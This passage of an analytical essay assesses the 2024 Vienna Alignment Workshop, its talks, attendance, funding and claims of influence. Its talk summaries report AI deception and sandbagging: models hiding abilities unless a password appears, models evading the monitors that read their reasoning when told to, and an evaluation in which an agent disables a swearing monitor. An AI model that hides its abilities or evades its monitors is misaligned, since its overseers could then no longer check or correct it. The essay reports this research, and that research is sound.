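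Tan mentions none of these results. She describes adversarial evaluations as a way to find and correct subtle flaws in AI behaviour, whereas Leike proposed them mainly as a way to measure whether supervision works. Her recap leaves out that Leike, the keynote speaker, doubted whether RLHF would scale, and that his team's critics had not clearly helped people judge.

### Elicitation and deception

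Leike then said that solving elicitation would largely solve deception too, or at least help a lot. He called this a "bold claim" and invited the audience to disagree. His examples of deception included a model undermining its tests, lying about its actions, or secretly adding security holes to code.

Developers use models to monitor other models. He argued that if they can get a monitor to use its full ability, and if detecting bad behaviour is easier than producing it, an agent of similar size could not misbehave undetected. The second condition is doubtful, because in the critic experiment even contractors working by hand wrote bugs that the critic missed at least some of the time.

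Leike also argued that a model which puts all its capacity into a task has none left for plotting. He granted that it might wait for a rare opportunity, but thought it would still have to spend some capacity on every task checking for one. That check might take almost no capacity, since it could be as simple as looking for a password. Krasheninnikov (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, had presented models that perform normally when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model.

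Krasheninnikov's results were otherwise encouraging for elicitation. Fine-tuning on only eight worked examples restored most of a model's hidden maths ability. Reinforcement learning, which doesn't need worked examples, was less reliable, and failed when none of the locked model's answers were good enough to reward. This unreliability is a problem for Leike's project, because nobody can write good examples for tasks beyond human ability.

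His most convincing argument was that developers could train a model to deceive, see whether their defences catch it, and improve the defences if they don't. Testers at OpenAI have since done something similar, using instructions instead of training. In a September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra models could, when told to, evade the monitors that read their written reasoning. Across its alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

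Leike hoped to use elicitation to build an automated alignment researcher, a system perhaps slightly more capable than human researchers and aligned well enough for people to trust its work. It would help align better versions of itself, so people would not have to work out alone how to align a superintelligence. People would supervise it by judging its research, which he thought was easier than doing the research.

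The plan depends on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad, and Leike acknowledged that such research often has no known right answers, the difficulty he began with. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Krasheninnikov and his colleagues had built their locked models mainly with this in mind, and one of his examples was a model that doesn't fully criticise another AI's work. The models were so easy to unlock that he became slightly less worried about sandbagging. But his group knew exactly which ability was hidden in each model, whereas a developer reading a model's alignment research would not know how much better it could have been.

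### Nine thousand papers on one problem

Carlini (2024), in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, gave a warning from computer security. About ten years earlier, researchers had discovered that tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. In his example, a model recognised a cat, but after changes that people can barely see, it labelled the picture guacamole with 99 per cent confidence. Researchers had since written more than 9,000 papers on the problem and made very little progress.

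The attack uses the same mathematics as training. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error, while an attacker adjusts the image in small steps to increase the error. Researchers kept testing defences incorrectly, even though the shared mathematics should make testing easy.

Carlini demonstrated this on a defence published that year at a top computer security conference. The defended model classified 92 per cent of ordinary images correctly. When he ran the defenders' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100 per cent, even though an attack should lower it. He then changed one character in the test to push the images in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to 5 per cent.

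He also showed the best results in the field, since one bad paper is weak evidence. Accuracy under attack on a standard set of small images had improved steadily up to 2020. If that trend had continued, accuracy would have reached about 90 per cent by 2024, but it levelled off.

Carlini thought language models would be harder to evaluate than image classifiers. An image classifier has a simple goal, the correct label, but nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a reply explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even with a formula, an attacker could not improve a prompt by tiny steps as with an image, because text consists of separate words. Testers would have to rely on people trying attacks by hand. Gleave asked whether text might be easier to defend, since there are far fewer possible inputs. Carlini agreed that it might, but said he could tell within two days whether an image defence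 worked, and he didn't think anyone could do that for a language model.

He advised alignment researchers to choose problems that don't require them to solve this one first. Leike's problem may well require it, because training a model against an overseer is in effect a search for outputs that fool the overseer, much as an attacker searches for images that fool a classifier. Kirchner and colleagues attacked their small verifiers in three ways and found that fooling them took longer in later rounds, but acknowledged that their tests were far from complete.

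Carlini also addressed people who worry more about accidents than attackers. He said that if a determined adversary cannot make a model misbehave, chance won't either. Robustness to attack is therefore a good guarantee against accidents, but a model that attackers can fool will not necessarily go wrong by itself.

Later evaluations of language-model defences have mostly supported him. Defences that do well against a fixed list of known attacks often fail when testers design an attack specifically for them. In *Powering Up Capability Evaluations*, Casper (2024) described the field that October as a decade-long arms race in which new attacks quickly break new defences. By 2026, however, the safeguards on some leading models held up in tests that easily broke others. When a safeguard holds, it is still hard to know whether it was strong or the attack was weak.

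In Vienna, Casper proposed testing models under stresses greater than users can apply, by slightly changing their internal activity or their parameters. He took the idea from construction, where engineers may design a building to bear five times its maximum expected load. He reported that training models to withstand these internal changes made them harder to trick into giving harmful answers.

### What a small network learned about addition

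Bau had argued that people need to understand AI systems to stay in control of them. Nanda (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, gave an example of such understanding. He had studied a small network trained to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The network first memorised its training examples, then, after much more training on the same data, abruptly began to get new ones right.

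Nanda worked out the method it had learned. The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle, so adding two numbers means making one rotation after the other. To add 100 and 20, for example, it turns 100/113 of the way round and then another 20/113. That makes one full turn and 7/113 of another, so the answer is 7. The network does this at six different frequencies and combines the rotations with school trigonometry, using formulas such as

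cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

He found repeating wave patterns throughout the network and could read some steps of the method directly from the network's parameters. Performance got much worse when he removed the parts that the method needs, and slightly better when he removed everything else. This is strong evidence that the explanation is right, but it covers only a tiny network doing a task with an exact mathematical solution.

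For large models, Nanda was most excited about sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal activity into separate concepts. Researchers had used them to find a concept for unsafe code that also responded to pictures of browser security warnings. Strengthening another concept made Anthropic's model Claude describe its physical form as the Golden Gate Bridge. Nanda said it was not yet clear whether the technique was useful for practical problems such as preventing false statements.

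Tan reports that Nanda considered interpretability "an essential cornerstone" of AI safety. In the transcript, he more modestly calls it one of a few tools that might reveal whether a model is aligned. He was sceptical of hopes that it could provide proof-level guarantees, a view that differs from Russell's. When Gleave asked whether people could ever make sense of a fully decoded large model, Nanda said he expected broad outlines that they could reason about and a long tail of "random crap". He guessed that anything as important as a model's goals would be in the part people could understand, but nobody had tested this. By 2025 he had come to think that fully understanding such models was unrealistic.

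Vikrant Varma's lightning talk showed that a search for a model's knowledge can find something else. Varma (2024), in *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, tested a method that looks inside a model for a pattern that behaves consistently, as truth should, though many other things are consistent too. When he and his colleagues added the opinion of an irrelevant character called Alice to film reviews, the method picked up Alice's opinion more strongly than whether the review was positive.

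### Tests for dangerous abilities

Mary Phuong argued that tests could supply some of the evidence Toner had found lacking in government. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) began with early signs of severe risk. In an OpenAI study, experts judged that people with access to a language model planned a "slightly better" biological attack than people without one. Tan's recap omits the word "slightly". Phuong also cited work by Daniel Kang's group, whose AI agents had hacked websites and exploited real software vulnerabilities without human help.

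Google DeepMind had recently published its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers seven threats, including cyberattacks, help for amateurs or experts in creating biological threats, and AI that could replace a machine-learning researcher. For each threat, the company committed to run tests that would give a warning some time before a model reached a "critical" level of ability, and then to tighten its security or restrict the model's release.

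The tests included hacking puzzles, attempts to talk volunteers into acting against their own interests, and a task in which an agent had to write a swear word, which required it to notice and disable a monitor that blocked swearing. Phuong said the tests were "definitely not at the threshold" that would justify radical action, and that persuading people to act would take harder and more realistic tests.

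Her team also measured how close a failing model was to passing by counting the bits of help it needed. For instance, if a person has to choose the best of eight options for the agent at one step, that counts as three bits, because three yes-or-no answers can single out one option in eight. If the count fell from 40 to 10 over successive models, it would give warning that they were getting closer to passing, even if all of them still failed.

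The warning might be short, because scores on most tests had risen by about 20 per cent in the two or three months between two Gemini models. A few weeks of deliberately trying to elicit better performance added around another 30 per cent, so a low score may reflect how little effort the testers made. This was still a concern two years later, when *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of its July meeting, listed evaluations that use only a fraction of the computing power available to models in deployment.

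A larger experiment on biological risk has since had a more reassuring result than Phuong's opening example. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. The OpenAI study had asked experts to judge written plans, but a better plan is of limited use to someone who can't carry it out. The trial does not show what later models could do for novices, or what any model could do for trained biologists, whom DeepMind's framework treats as a separate threat.

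## What the organisers reported about aims, attendance and influence

FAR.AI runs the Alignment Workshops to bring machine-learning researchers together with people who work on AI safety. On the Vienna panel, Krakovna recalled helping to organise conferences for the two groups about ten years earlier, when they were "very separate communities", and said that even starting a conversation between them had taken considerable effort. Krueger remembered the machine-learning researchers of that time as "very hostile" to worries about advanced AI.

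Both thought attitudes had changed by 2024 and connected the change with language models. Krueger said in *Current Issues in AI Safety* that people could dismiss the subject as a crazy idea until ChatGPT came out. This makes the workshops' influence harder to judge, because FAR.AI began hosting them when interest was already rising fast.

### Four aims

FAR.AI's descriptions of its events give four different aims, one of which is to inform. FAR.AI wrote in *What's New at FAR.AI* that its workshops "educate ML researchers on the latest AI safety research". The *Vienna Alignment Workshop* page gives a similar aim for the whole series, which is for participants to understand the risks of advanced AI and possible ways of dealing with them.

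The workshops also aim to connect people. The 2023 round-up mentions helping participants find collaborators and stay in the field. Richard Ngo opened the New Orleans workshop that December with a slightly different goal, which *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2024) summarises as bridging diverse approaches to AI risk. This was partly about connecting safety researchers with each other, and a programme that suits them may be a poor introduction for newcomers. Vienna had something for both groups, since Nanda surveyed his whole field and several lightning talks covered unfinished work.

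The third aim is to advance research. On its *Past Events* page, FAR.AI says its events do this by sharing early results and bringing attention to promising work.

FAR.AI also wants to shape policy and research priorities, but it links this aim to "focused workshops, international dialogues and technical seminars", and the Alignment Workshop doesn't clearly belong to any of these. Since 2025, FAR.AI has held a separate conference in Washington for policymakers and technical experts. Government staff attended the Vienna workshop, and some may have taken ideas back to their governments, but Tan names no policy that the workshop influenced.

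### How many people came

According to FAR.AI's page *San Francisco Alignment Workshop*, researchers from AI companies and universities organised the first Alignment Workshop, in February 2023. FAR.AI hosted the second, in New Orleans, and six more by July 2026. Two new employees, Lindsay Murachver and Vael Gates, led the work on the Vienna workshop and on the Bay Area workshop three months later.

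The organisers have published an attendance figure for every workshop. Tan gave an exact number for Vienna and did so again in *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). FAR.AI rounded the figures in its later accounts, *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) and *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*.

| Workshop | Days | Attendance | Source |
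|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, February 2023 | 2 | 80 | *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* |
| New Orleans, December 2023 | 2 | 149 | *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* |
| Vienna, July 2024 | 1 | 129 | Tan |
| Bay Area (Santa Cruz), October 2024 | 2 | 160 | Tan |
| Singapore, April 2025 | 1 | over 150 | *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* |
| San Diego, December 2025 | 2 | over 300 | *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* |
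| London, March 2026 | 2 | more than 200 | *London Alignment Workshop 2026* |
| Seoul, July 2026 | 1 | nearly 200 | *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* |

Vienna was the smallest of the seven workshops that FAR.AI hosted. Attendance doesn't show how popular it was, because the organisers choose whom to invite and these accounts don't include the number of applicants. The size of the room may have limited attendance.

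The figure of 149 for attendance at the New Orleans workshop comes from the fuller account published in February 2024, and is probably better than the one in FAR.AI's 2023 round-up. The round-up gives 140 in one place and "over 140" in another. It is dated 1 December, nine days before the workshop began, although it describes the event in the past tense. A copy of the February account now opens with a press release about the 2025 Washington conference, so the first number on the page, "over 150", refers to that conference.

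In the newsletter *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review* (2024), Gleave wrote that FAR.AI had hosted its "largest-ever Alignment Workshops yet in Vienna and the Bay Area". This was true of the Bay Area workshop, but Vienna had 20 fewer participants than New Orleans, and its social drew about 250 people, compared with more than 500 in New Orleans.

The claim might still be true if Gleave was counting Monday's unconference. If at least 21 of the nearly 100 people there had not attended on Sunday, the two days in Vienna drew more people than the New Orleans workshop. FAR.AI hasn't published how many people attended both days. Gleave may instead have been combining the two 2024 workshops, which had 289 participants in total. The newsletter included a request for donations, so he may also have exaggerated a little.

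### Money and recordings

No separate budget for Vienna seems to be public. The closest figure is a $166,500 grant for the New Orleans workshop from Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. That comes to about $1,120 for each of the 149 participants, or $560 a day. The grant may not have covered the full cost, and prices in Vienna may have been different.

FAR.AI spent $1,957,949 on events and workshops in 2024, about 23 per cent of its spending that year, according to its tax return. FAR.AI offers the form for download on a page headed *We are committed to transparency*, and the data site Siviq reproduces the figures. The money paid for the Vienna and Bay Area workshops and several smaller meetings. Dividing the whole sum among the two workshops' participants gives about $6,800 each, before general overheads. The true average must be lower, perhaps much lower, because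 the total also covers the smaller meetings.

Three months before the Vienna workshop, Open Philanthropy awarded FAR.AI a larger grant, $1.8 million over two years, for a programme called FAR Futures. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* (2024) describes the programme as events, outreach and other activities to "build and coordinate" AI safety research and governance. Some of this money probably went to the workshop, though the grant page doesn't mention it. Open Philanthropy followed this grant in 2025 with $6.65 million over another two years, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)*.

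Open Philanthropy more than tripled its support, so it was presumably satisfied, and it may have seen evidence that outsiders have not. But the short public descriptions of its grants contain no evaluation of the workshops, and the money was also for other activities. Neither FAR.AI nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published a survey of participants.

The recordings could reach many more people than attended the workshop. FAR.AI lists them on its website without viewing figures, but YouTube normally displays a view count beside each video. These counts would be a rough guide to influence at best, because some viewers leave after a few seconds, and a technical talk may matter more to ten people working on the problem than to a thousand casual viewers.

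### The claims of influence

At the end of the Vienna recap, Tan writes that the workshop "fostered a stronger community committed to aligning AI with human values", but she gives no measure of this. She wrote almost the same sentence about the Bay Area workshop that December, and FAR.AI's staff reused the Vienna sentence for Singapore, changing only the name of the city. It reads like a standard closing line, so it is not evidence of what happened in Vienna.

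FAR.AI made a much bigger claim for New Orleans, calling that workshop "a catalyst that brought AI alignment into the mainstream". It cited positive feedback from attendees but gave no numbers. The claim is hard to believe of a meeting of 149 people held a year after ChatGPT's release, and it doesn't fit what Krakovna and Krueger said in Vienna about why attitudes had changed. The more recent accounts are more restrained. In its account of Seoul, FAR.AI even wrote that there was "no single conclusion at the end of the day", and concentrated on what the speakers had found.

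One of FAR.AI's smaller meetings, an April 2024 workshop on Guaranteed Safe AI, led to something more concrete, a position paper setting out the shared principles of that approach. The participants had already arrived at similar ideas independently, so they might have written a similar paper without the workshop, but the paper can at least be examined. Tan does not claim that the Vienna workshop produced anything comparable.

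FAR.AI calls the Alignment Workshop "the leading alignment research event" on a page headed *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*. FAR.AI's list of past events includes praise from three well-known researchers. Brad Knox called the workshop the most productive academic event "per unit of time" he had attended. Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind said it was becoming her "go-to event in alignment". Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, credited FAR.AI's conferences and community support with coordinating global action on safety research.

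All three have helped with FAR.AI's events. Knox was on the programme committee for Vienna. Dragan was on the committee for the Bay Area Alignment Workshop and gave its opening talk. Bengio gave the keynote in New Orleans, Singapore and San Diego. The quotations are undated, so Knox and Dragan may have joined the committees because they had enjoyed an earlier workshop, which would make their praise more credible. But FAR.AI chose which quotations to print, and none of the three describes research that changed because of a workshop.

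The published programmes are a small independent check on whether a community has lasted. Of the 23 panellists and speakers in Vienna, not counting Gleave, at least seven took part in a later workshop in the series: Casper, Conitzer, Gopalan, Hadfield, Krakovna, Nanda and Trager. Casper was on the programme of every workshop from Vienna to Seoul. People who had found Vienna a waste of time would probably have declined, so their return is mild evidence in the workshop's favour. But it also shows that FAR.AI tends to invite people it already knows, and most of the seven were established in the field before Vienna.

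### A newcomer in London

*My First AI Safety Workshop* (2026) is the most informative account of what a participant gained, though it is about the London workshop, almost two years after Vienna. The writer was a former physicist who had worked on machine learning in industry and was on a research fellowship in Cambridge. The writer's project was about "unlearning", the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and how to tell whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped outputting it.

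The writer had three or four one-to-one meetings a day, scheduled through the Swapcard app, and many more conversations over coffee and meals. The question of why researchers usually study a model's activations, the internal signals that change with each input, rather than its fixed weights came up repeatedly. Several people replied by asking what exactly the writer wanted to find out, which was more useful than a direct answer. Two people independently recommended the same researcher, who then criticised the project as if he were reviewing a paper. Another person suggested a possible collaboration after the fellowship.

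These specific benefits match FAR.AI's aim of connecting people better than anything in the official accounts. The writer also learned from the talks, but thought "the conversations were where the real value was". If that was also true in Vienna, the recap and recordings preserve the less valuable part of the day. Gleave asked participants in Vienna to use the same app to send questions to the panel, but there is no similar account of whom they met.

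The writer describes this as one newcomer's impression of one workshop, and the collaboration was still only a possibility at the time of writing. Roughly 15 per cent of the fellows who applied received an invitation, about four people, which implies around 27 applicants. The writer thought people were more willing to talk to a stranger because everyone there had got through the same selection process.

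### What would count as evidence

The Vienna workshop had 129 participants, but FAR.AI would also have to report how many were new to AI safety for readers to judge whether it informed newcomers. If 100 of them already worked in the field, for example, the workshop could have introduced only 29 people to it. Tan says what kinds of organisation the participants came from, but not how experienced they were.

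Satisfaction surveys are worth running because organisers can learn from them whether people found the sessions useful and would come again. But people can enjoy a workshop and then carry on as before, and those who disliked it may not reply.

New collaborations are closer to what FAR.AI wants. It could look for papers by participants who had never written together, allowing a year or two for publication. Outsiders can try this only for the speakers and committee members, because the recap and event page don't name the other participants. Even then, two people in a small field might well have met elsewhere, especially with ICML in the same city that week.

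Changes to participants' research are the hardest to establish. FAR.AI could ask participants a year later to name a particular project they had started, dropped or redesigned because of a conversation at the workshop, and then check the answers against what they published. The London account is an early example of a useful answer, though it describes a change in the writer's thinking, as it was too soon for any change in research.

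Selective invitation biases all of these comparisons. Suppose 40 of 100 invited researchers publish work on alignment within two years, while only 10 of 100 people picked at random from the conference next door do so. The workshop seems to have led 30 more people to publish. But the organisers deliberately invited people who were interested in alignment, and perhaps 35 of them would have published anyway, in which case the workshop led only 5 more to publish. The better FAR.AI is at choosing people who are likely to publish, the more a simple comparison will exaggerate the workshop's effect.

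A fairer test would compare people who were equally likely to be invited. The London application form asked people about their experience, their goals and whom they wanted to meet, so FAR.AI already collects much of the necessary information. It could fill the last places by lottery from applicants it considers equally suitable, and a year later contact both those who got a place and those who didn't.

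One workshop would probably be too small for this. If 10 of the 20 people who won a place started a new collaboration, compared with 5 of the 20 who missed out, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. FAR.AI would have to combine the results of several workshops. The people who missed out could also watch the talks online or meet the same researchers at the social, which would make the workshop look less useful than it was.
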